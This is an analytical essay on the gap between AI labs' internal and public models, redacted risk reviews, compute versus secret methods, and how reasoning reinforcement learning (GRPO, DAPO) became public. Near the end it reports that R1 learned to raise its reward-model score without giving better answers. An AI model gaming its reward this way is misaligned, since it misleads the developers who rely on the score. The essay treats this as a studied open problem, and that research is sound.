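Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk and a table describing what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, its unpublished knowledge is still useful to its rivals. The full version would not have settled every question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations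 and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the number was so close to 2.

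Another challenge, from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), concerns the shape of the trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well. On this reading, Anthropic may indeed be moving twice as fast now, but for much of 2026 it was moving closer to 1.5 times as fast. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise. METR's wide range already allows for much of this, so the disagreement is mostly about when the acceleration began.

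### Why labs hold models back

Delaney and Acharya write that every major model spends months inside its lab before release while staff test its safety, measure its abilities and refine it. Bad results can lengthen the wait, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, and so can government concerns, as with GPT-5.6. Delaney and Acharya see a benefit in some delay, because security firms could use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a model as good.

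A lab can also use a very large model internally before it can afford to sell it, because a few thousand researchers need far fewer chips than hundreds of millions of customers. Before release, the lab may shrink the model, distil it into a smaller one, or wait for more chips. Staff can also use far more computing power on a single problem than ordinary users do. Wildeford's rough figure, which Mowshowitz quotes, is 10,000 times as much. If that is even roughly right, insiders would have a large practical advantage even with the same model.

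Competition can shorten or lengthen the delay. A lab whose rival has just launched something better has a strong reason to release what it has. But a released model also helps rivals, who can distil from it or use it to do their own research.

This last concern is central to Delaney and Acharya's argument that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, its owner may gain more by keeping it than by selling access. When they wrote, Google already had an internal coding assistant trained on its own data, and AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code. Models have become much more useful for research since then. The strongest model Anthropic's staff now use is also the strongest of the three unreleased models in the company's December charts. It scores 6.9 points higher than any model customers can buy.

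### Whether the hidden lead is growing

Delaney and Acharya predicted that the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that labs might never release some important systems. Anthropic's scores seem at first to support them. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5 in the autumn, and the November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, those leads equal roughly three, seven and twelve weeks of progress.

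That is weak evidence for a trend. All the figures come from one company, across two versions of its index, and the smallest leads may compare two versions of the same pretrained model. The internal lead also rises and falls with releases, as the open-weight lag does. If Anthropic released its November model in January, the lead would drop to whatever Anthropic had built since November.

Faster progress can also widen the capability gap even if the release delay stays the same. At 29 points a year, a 60-day delay leaves the public 4.8 points behind. At the slower pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year if METR's estimate is right, the same delay would have left the public 2.5 points behind.

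The main evidence against a large gap is the pace of Anthropic's releases, which shows that it is releasing at least some of its progress. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Fable 5 followed in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 in November.

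However, a lab could release a new model every two months and still have finished each one six months earlier, so frequent releases do not prove that the delay is short. The December scores are better evidence, since the model Anthropic launched in November was stronger than its best listed internal model from August. That puts the delay at under three months, somewhat less than the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release. The delay therefore does not seem to have grown, though the lead in capability may well have.

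Both figures depend on what labs choose to reveal, so a lab that quietly withheld a strong model for a year would not appear in them. By 5 December, Google had not published a comparable record, although people were calling on it to follow OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders have tested Google's unreleased models, however. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the evaluator had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk study in spring 2026.

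Standing access would make the delay much easier to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. If they recorded when each internal model first reached a given score, they could measure *I*(*s*) directly instead of inferring it from charts published months later.

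## Why matching a model's score does not mean knowing how it was made

An evaluator inside a lab could record when each internal model reached a given score. The dates would show how far ahead the lab was, but they would not help anyone outside build the same model. Someone restarting AI development from public sources needs to know how developers got their scores, and those methods do not necessarily become public when others match the scores.

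Each method has its own knowledge lag, which ends only when a description becomes public that would let a competent team get the method working. Most launch announcements don't meet that standard. A frontier model combines many methods. Some are in textbooks or papers, but others exist only in a lab's files, and the lag for those is still growing. Outsiders can't list the unpublished methods, so nobody can average the knowledge lag the way Epoch AI averages the capability lag.

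Unpublished methods of some value almost certainly exist, though. When Anthropic cut material from METR's October assessment, rival developers could already buy access to its models, so Anthropic evidently thought that using the models had not revealed whatever it removed.

### How scores and methods come apart

The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a closed model's answers. The new model may do nearly as well as the original on similar questions, but the answers don't show how the closed lab chose its data, built its practice tasks or kept the training stable. If a pause cut off the supply of better closed models, the developer would have nothing new to copy and would have to work out the methods itself.

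A developer can also know a method well and still lack the chips to show it. Marin is an open development project with non-profit funding. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes its newest model, Snowball, for which all the information needed to repeat the training is public on GitHub and Discord. Snowball is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network works on any one fragment of text, in this case about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters. Marin trained it on 10 trillion fragments. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per fragment, which gives

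6 × (2 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

California and New York start to treat a model as frontier when its training run reaches 10^26 operations, about 800 times the size of Marin's. Anyone with enough chips for a run that large could use Marin's recipe at a much larger scale than Marin has.

Two developers may also reach similar scores by different methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in February 2025, and neither would have learned the other's method by matching its score. According to 机器之心, GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, 10 points above GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5, 10.5 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pretraining loss fell clearly between OpenAI's two models but not between Anthropic's, so Anthropic's gain probably came from later stages of training.

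Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing how it made the model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, everyone got access to the model's abilities the same day, but the knowledge of how to make it largely stayed within the company.

The knowledge lag can therefore be shorter or longer than the capability lag. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, public knowledge of how the closed models were made may trail by four weeks or four years, depending on the method.

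### What open releases leave out

Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open model releases in August 2026. None came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The review covers prominent models, so others may come with such recipes. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

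An open-weight release reveals a fair amount about a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into fragments, a full account of the network's architecture and enough code to run it. The knowledge lag for architecture therefore ends by release day at the latest. The definition does not require the training text and its proportions, the practice tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, or the record of what the developer tried and dropped. Developers often describe some of this in a technical report, but they choose how much to disclose.

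It is also hard to tell from weights alone which decision made a model good. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to measure what a model does and compare it with others, but only sometimes enough to explain its behaviour by its internal workings, which may also require the data or the training code. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro writes unusually good code. Its architecture, pretraining text and reinforcement learning setup all shaped the same weights. To separate their effects, a researcher would need all three in order to retrain the model with one changed.

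Fully open projects exist largely to make such experiments possible. *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), offers the "entire model flow", meaning every stage from the data to the finished model, and lets users trace the model back to its training data. Ai2 also trains families of models with one recipe at several sizes. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents the latest family, five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Wiggers notes that researchers used the shared recipe and saved intermediate versions of an earlier family, Pythia, to study how models memorise text and develop new abilities. Models this small are cheap to experiment on, though what works on them may not work on a model a hundred times larger.

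A government laboratory starting afresh could use Kimi's weights to run a strong model on the first day. It could also use the Olmo or Marin releases to train a weaker model from scratch and understand why each step was there. It would presumably do both, and use the strong model to try to improve the weaker one's recipe.

### How far fully open models trail open-weight ones

Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The upper figure fits Feuer's description of Snowball as equal in quality to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, nearly fifteen months before Feuer's post.

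Comparing Snowball only with models of similar size can make the lag look shorter. The first open-weight model of any size to reach Snowball's level came out no later than the first of similar size, and possibly much earlier, so Snowball is at least nine to fifteen months behind the open-weight field as a whole. However, Snowball may not be the best fully open model. Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 in December 2025, and if that or another fully open model is stronger on a given test, the lag on that test is shorter.

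Fully open models are also released less often than open-weight ones, so the lag has more time to grow. The newest fully open model on a list Lambert showed in October 2026 was Olmo 3, which was then eleven months old. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models had four from 2026.

A year is a reasonable central estimate, though more likely too short than too long. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, and adding that lag puts fully open models roughly one to two years behind the released frontier. The sum is crude because Feuer's comparison uses different tests from the others.

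Some of this lag comes from a lack of money. Snowball's training run was tiny by the standards of the leading labs, and Marin is still finding better methods. Its base model beat the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the tests used at that model's launch, with a tenth of the computation. But Feuer also says that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with the labs' own, and that very little good reinforcement learning data is publicly available. Other young companies get around these gaps by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams to build private software.

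Snowball shows that people can reach its level with entirely public methods. A richer developer could reach a higher level by running the same methods on many more chips. How much higher depends on how much of a frontier model's ability comes from computing power and how much from methods that only its maker knows.

### Computing power or secret methods

Three researchers at MIT tried to measure this directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

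ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models of a given period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models from a given developer. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The other terms can also be expressed as multiples of compute. A developer with a given ν scores as well as one with ν = 0 that uses 10^(ν/β) times the compute. On this measure, shared progress between the first period and the last had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The most efficient developer's advantage over the small developers that served as the baseline was equivalent to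 61 times the compute.

At the frontier, though, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, and that secret methods matter more for making small, cheap models.

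The results for the closed labs are much less certain than those headline figures suggest. In the full sample, OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to a factor of about 10 and Anthropic's to about 9, but the standard errors are so large that neither effect is statistically significant. In a smaller sample of 61 large models from major developers, the coefficients imply that OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. This would be an estimate of the gap between a closed lab and an open-weight one, but the standard error on OpenAI's coefficient is larger than the difference between the two coefficients.

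"Secret sauce" here is a broad label that also covers distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A distilled model looks efficient because the count of its training compute leaves out the teacher's. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent, and it used about a fiftieth of the compute that Google's Flan UL2 had needed. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the same developer's models, so one very efficient model is poor evidence that its maker has a lasting secret.

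Kaplan gave nearly the opposite account in December 2026, writing that better algorithms had dominated the growth of model capabilities over the past few years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan even thought a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the compute figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

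The MIT study and Kaplan disagree about what explains growth from 2023 to early 2025. Their subjects are partly different, because the study explains differences between developers up to March 2025 and Kaplan explains growth over time. But the study also compares Llama 2 with GPT-4.5, which is a comparison over time, and it attributes all of the growth between them to compute.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the study leaves out. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale still mattered most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that every model to advance the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. The MIT data therefore end before the period when Kaplan's claim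 is most plausible.

The choice of test also matters. GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the MIT data, and the study puts its training at 10^27.6 operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, scored higher on Anthropic's index. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If both compute figures are right, Claude used about a fortieth of the compute or less. Anthropic's index may favour its own models, but that alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

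However, the figure of 10^27.6 is an outside estimate, as are the study's figures for other large closed models. If GPT-4.5 took 10^26 operations, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 1.7 of the 2.5, and the odd finding that GPT-4.5 was very inefficient would disappear. Similarly, if Claude's compute was overestimated, the equation would attribute to scale gains that came from Anthropic's methods. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the sixteen models whose compute figures came from this outside source, and compute was still the main driver, but this left out several of the frontier models in question.

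Kaplan's evidence is also limited because it comes from one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but can't see their figures. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" Claude models still allows the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic has little obvious reason to understate its compute. It wants the legal threshold lowered to 10^25, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

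Chips matter a great deal in both accounts. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. In that post's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling experimental compute with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37 per cent. A better method may therefore come from earlier computing that isn't part of the final training run.

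Scale probably accounted for most of the progress in AI models until reasoning models arrived, and methods have contributed much more since, at least at Anthropic. If so, the labs' unpublished methods matter more at the end of 2026 than they did when the MIT data ended.

### Turning months into compute

Within limits, a developer with older methods can make up for them by using more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes it possible to estimate how many more. It splits a model's capability *C* into two parts:

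*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*F* is the number of operations in training, *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* improves by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. To find *k*, the paper compares models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a recipe. The average value of *k* is 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

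If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are *m* months old needs 6^(*m*/12) times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. The table also shows the paper's other estimate, ninefold a year (range 3 to 40), which is based on the models with the best methods for their size instead of those with the best scores.

| Age of methods | At 6× a year | At 9× a year | At 3× to 40× a year |
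|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| 8 months | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 to 12 |
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| 15 months | 9.4 | 16 | 3.9 to 101 |

Even the sixfold figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending mostly on which generation of Llama is used for *k*. As a rough check, shared progress in the MIT study was 7.5-fold over about nineteen months, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is lower than six, as one would expect of a figure that leaves out whatever individual developers kept to themselves.

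In the formula, *m* is the number of months by which an outsider's knowledge trails the lab's. The four-month capability lag of open-weight models is the wrong number to use for it, because distillation may have shortened that lag and a chip shortage may have lengthened it. The formula also assumes that an outsider knows everything the lab knew *m* months ago and nothing newer. Real public knowledge is patchier, since it includes some of last month's methods and lacks some that are three years old.

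Methods may also have started improving faster. The sixfold figure comes from models released up to late 2025, and METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. If methods alone improved at double the old rate, the gain would be sixfold every six months, or 36-fold a year, and a developer using methods four months out of date would need 3.3 times as much compute. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 reduced the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, a model as good as Fable 5 would take 10^26 operations with the new methods and 3 × 10^26 without them.

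Distillation can make catching up easier than the table implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, so its figures describe a developer who trains without a stronger teacher model. After a pause begins, a developer could still distill from any open-weight model it had already downloaded.

Scale causes a further difficulty, since many methods help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. The sixfold estimate assumes the same saving at every scale, for lack of data to test it. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a violator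 with methods a year ahead of the public ones could get as much from 16 chips as an outsider could from 96. If many of those methods help only in very large runs, the real advantage would be smaller. A laboratory restarting at full scale would have the reverse problem, because the methods it lacked would be the ones that mattered most at that size.

A cap on training runs may also forbid an honest developer from using the extra compute. And no amount of compute can supply some things, such as the private data a lab has gathered from experts and customers, though a model can generate a partial substitute for that data.

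Spending more cannot make up for a missing method when that method opens up abilities that older methods hardly reach. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o1 but scored 5.5 points lower on Anthropic's index, because OpenAI had trained o1 to reason. Before DeepSeek published the method behind R1 in January 2025, an outsider who knew only how to pretrain could have spent six or even sixty times as much and still not had a model that worked through problems as o1 did.

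## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: a secret method that became public

The reinforcement learning method behind OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example of a private training technique becoming public. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. In between, many outsiders pursued ideas that turned out to be unnecessary.

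### What outsiders guessed

OpenAI did give some clues in its announcement. It said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason at length before answering. Two charts showed the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training and for answering, but the compute axes had no absolute figures. OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the practice tasks or explain how it scored the model's attempts. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

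Many researchers guessed that o1 relied on tree search, the technique DeepMind had used to master Go. The model proposes several next steps, and a program explores the most promising ones before choosing a solution. Others guessed that OpenAI had trained a process reward model, a second network that grades each step of a solution. Both guesses were reasonable. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, had shown that a step-grading model picked out correct solutions better than a model trained only on final answers.

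Several teams built on these guesses. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released in November 2024, used tree search. In January 2025, Microsoft's rStar-Math combined search with step grading and raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 59 to 90 per cent. So both ideas can work, at least for small models and school mathematics.

DeepSeek tried both grading individual reasoning steps and tree search, and gave up on them. In the January paper, its researchers reported that a single step was hard to define and even harder to grade reliably, and that tree search faced far too many possible continuations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the expanded version of that paper, add that they did not use neural networks to grade reasoning, because a model learns to exploit them in long training runs. Instead, they used simple rules that checked only the final answer.

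Moonshot published a report the same week on its Kimi k1.5 model, which was also trained without tree search or step grading. OpenAI has never published o1's full method, so outsiders can't be sure it was the same. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The true knowledge lag was probably longer than the 130 days. Reuters reported on an OpenAI project named Q* in November 2023 and later linked it to the work that became o1. If OpenAI already had the core method then, the lag was about fourteen months.

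DeepSeek had a working version of the method well before it published. It put a preview of R1 on its chat service on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek may have started work on it before September, so this doesn't prove that ten weeks were enough to work out the method from OpenAI's clues.

### How the algorithm works

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Outsiders had the algorithm but did not know that something this simple would work so well on a strong base model.

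For each practice question, the model writes a group of answers. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero, the first model it trained this way. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

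The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | No signal | No signal |

When only one of a model's answers to a hard question is right, that answer has a large effect on training. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need practice tasks that the model gets right on some attempts but not all.

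The usual algorithm before GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That network is often about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. The prediction is also difficult, because a promising start can still lead to a wrong answer. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the group's average score.

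The last step is the update. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer *i* under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*

The clip limits how far a single update can go. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common setting, and an update would make one of the four right answers 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The algorithm uses the smaller term, so raising that answer's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update adds nothing to the objective. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over a full run.

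The rewards were basic. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran code for programming contests against a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning between the correct markers. If all 16 answers do that, the second reward raises every score by the same amount and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

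### What the training achieved

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples. The model wrote 512 answers to 32 questions in each training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question.

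The model's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

Other companies' models may have contributed to R1-Zero's performance. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages in the base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they did not include these deliberately. They also think the large amount of mathematics and code in that text enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. The same algorithm might work less well on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots existed.

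R1-Zero was hard to use as a product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and often ignored formatting instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in four stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it fine-tuned the model on a mixed dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, puts this dataset at about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. Finally, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of tasks.

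| Test (score in per cent) | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SWE Verified, software bugs | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |

The finished R1 was barely better than R1-Zero on the AIME and worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5 against R1-Zero's 75.8. Most of the extra work went into making the model pleasant to use. The first stage of that work lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

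### What DeepSeek disclosed, and what it kept

The January paper explained the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the stages. It left out most of the settings another team would need to repeat the run. DeepSeek supplied many of these in the expanded version, which *Nature* published after peer review in September 2025.

The clip setting ε shows why the missing settings mattered. DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, fifty times the common value of 0.2. Guo and colleagues say the setting plays a "crucial role" because too low a value discards the learning signal from many text fragments, and too high a value can make training unstable. They credit particular researchers with discovering that a large clip helps. A team that followed the January paper's correct description of the algorithm but used 0.2 would quite possibly have trained a disappointing model.

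The expanded version also put the cost of R1's training at about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. DeepSeek described its training data and released samples of it, but not the full set of questions or the training code. Hugging Face had started the Open-R1 project within days of the original release to rebuild the missing pieces.

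### What public researchers have added since

By March 2025, researchers had shown that DeepSeek's January paper was not enough to reproduce its results. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open-weight base model from Alibaba. It reached 30 per cent on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for its own run on a Qwen model of the same size. After a series of changes, their method, DAPO, reached 50 per cent in about half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run.

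Yu and colleagues raised the upper clip limit, having found independently that the standard limit was too tight. They also dropped questions that the model always or never solved, which added 8 points by itself. In addition, they corrected the weight of long answers in the update and softened the penalty for answers that exceeded the length limit. They published their code and about 17,000 training questions.

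DAPO fits the definition of a usable description better than DeepSeek's January paper does. If the count runs to DAPO's publication, the public waited 187 days after o1-preview, rather than the 130 days to DeepSeek's paper.

Other researchers questioned the GRPO formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as the first table shows. Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that this was a bias and proposed dropping the division. Ai2 dropped it in Olmo 3, adopted several of DAPO's changes, and released its reinforcement learning data and code. For Olmo 3.1, in December 2025, Ai2 continued the run for another 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the roughly 100,000 that R1-Zero took. Eleven months after R1, anyone could study and repeat a reinforcement learning run of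 about that size.

Developers also need to know whether a run is worth continuing. For pretraining, they can use small runs to forecast a large one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for an equivalent in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that success on held-out questions follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*L* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

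*R*₀ is the model's starting success rate, *L* is the ceiling it approaches, *C* is the compute used so far, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a run that has used four times *C*ₘ has made 80 per cent of the total gain, and each further percentage point takes more compute than the one before.

A few of the choices Khatri and colleagues tested changed the ceiling, but most only changed how fast the model approached it. A developer who compares two methods early in a run may therefore choose the one that improves faster at first, even if its ceiling is lower. Khatri and colleagues used the curve to predict the outcome of a single run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early part, and the prediction held up well. Labs with larger budgets had presumably drawn such curves earlier.

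By the end of 2025 the basic method was common knowledge. Willison (2025) quotes a review in which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described training on automatically checkable rewards as the new stage that became standard in building models that year.

More recent reports from Chinese developers deal mainly with agents, which use tools over many steps. An agent's attempts at a task vary widely in length, and if training waits for the slowest one, most of the chips sit idle. In early 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5 report described an asynchronous system, in which the model keeps producing attempts on some chips while others update its weights. Some of the attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, and the algorithm has to allow for that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 report, from about the same time, explained how to train a model to divide a job among several copies that work in parallel.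 DeepSeek had written in December 2025 that it used more than 1,800 artificial environments to train V3.2.

### What is still private

The algorithm, its main corrections, and large sets of checkable mathematics and coding questions are now public, but public knowledge of the rest of the method still has gaps.

| Part of the method | What outsiders have | What they mostly lack |
|---|---|---|
| Task environments | Mathematics, coding contests, some software tasks | The large collections that labs build or buy |
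| Graders for work without checkable answers | Basic recipes, and accounts of how they fail | Graders that survive long training |
| Long agent runs | System designs and some code | The full environments, and the many fixes that keep training stable |
| Compute shares | Figures for a few open-weight and fully open models | How closed labs divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning |

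Environments are probably the largest gap. SemiAnalysis points out that scaling up reinforcement learning takes a steady stream of new tasks. DeepSeek disclosed how many environments it built for V3.2, but another team would still have to build its own.

Graders are harder to assess from outside. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to pick the better answer in each pair, and another on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. It used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. With more steps, R1 learned to raise its score from the reward model without giving better answers. Guo and colleagues called this an open problem, and wrote that they had relied on human-written examples for such tasks. The leading labs may have solved it since, or may simply pay experts for more and better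 examples, but their published work doesn't show which.

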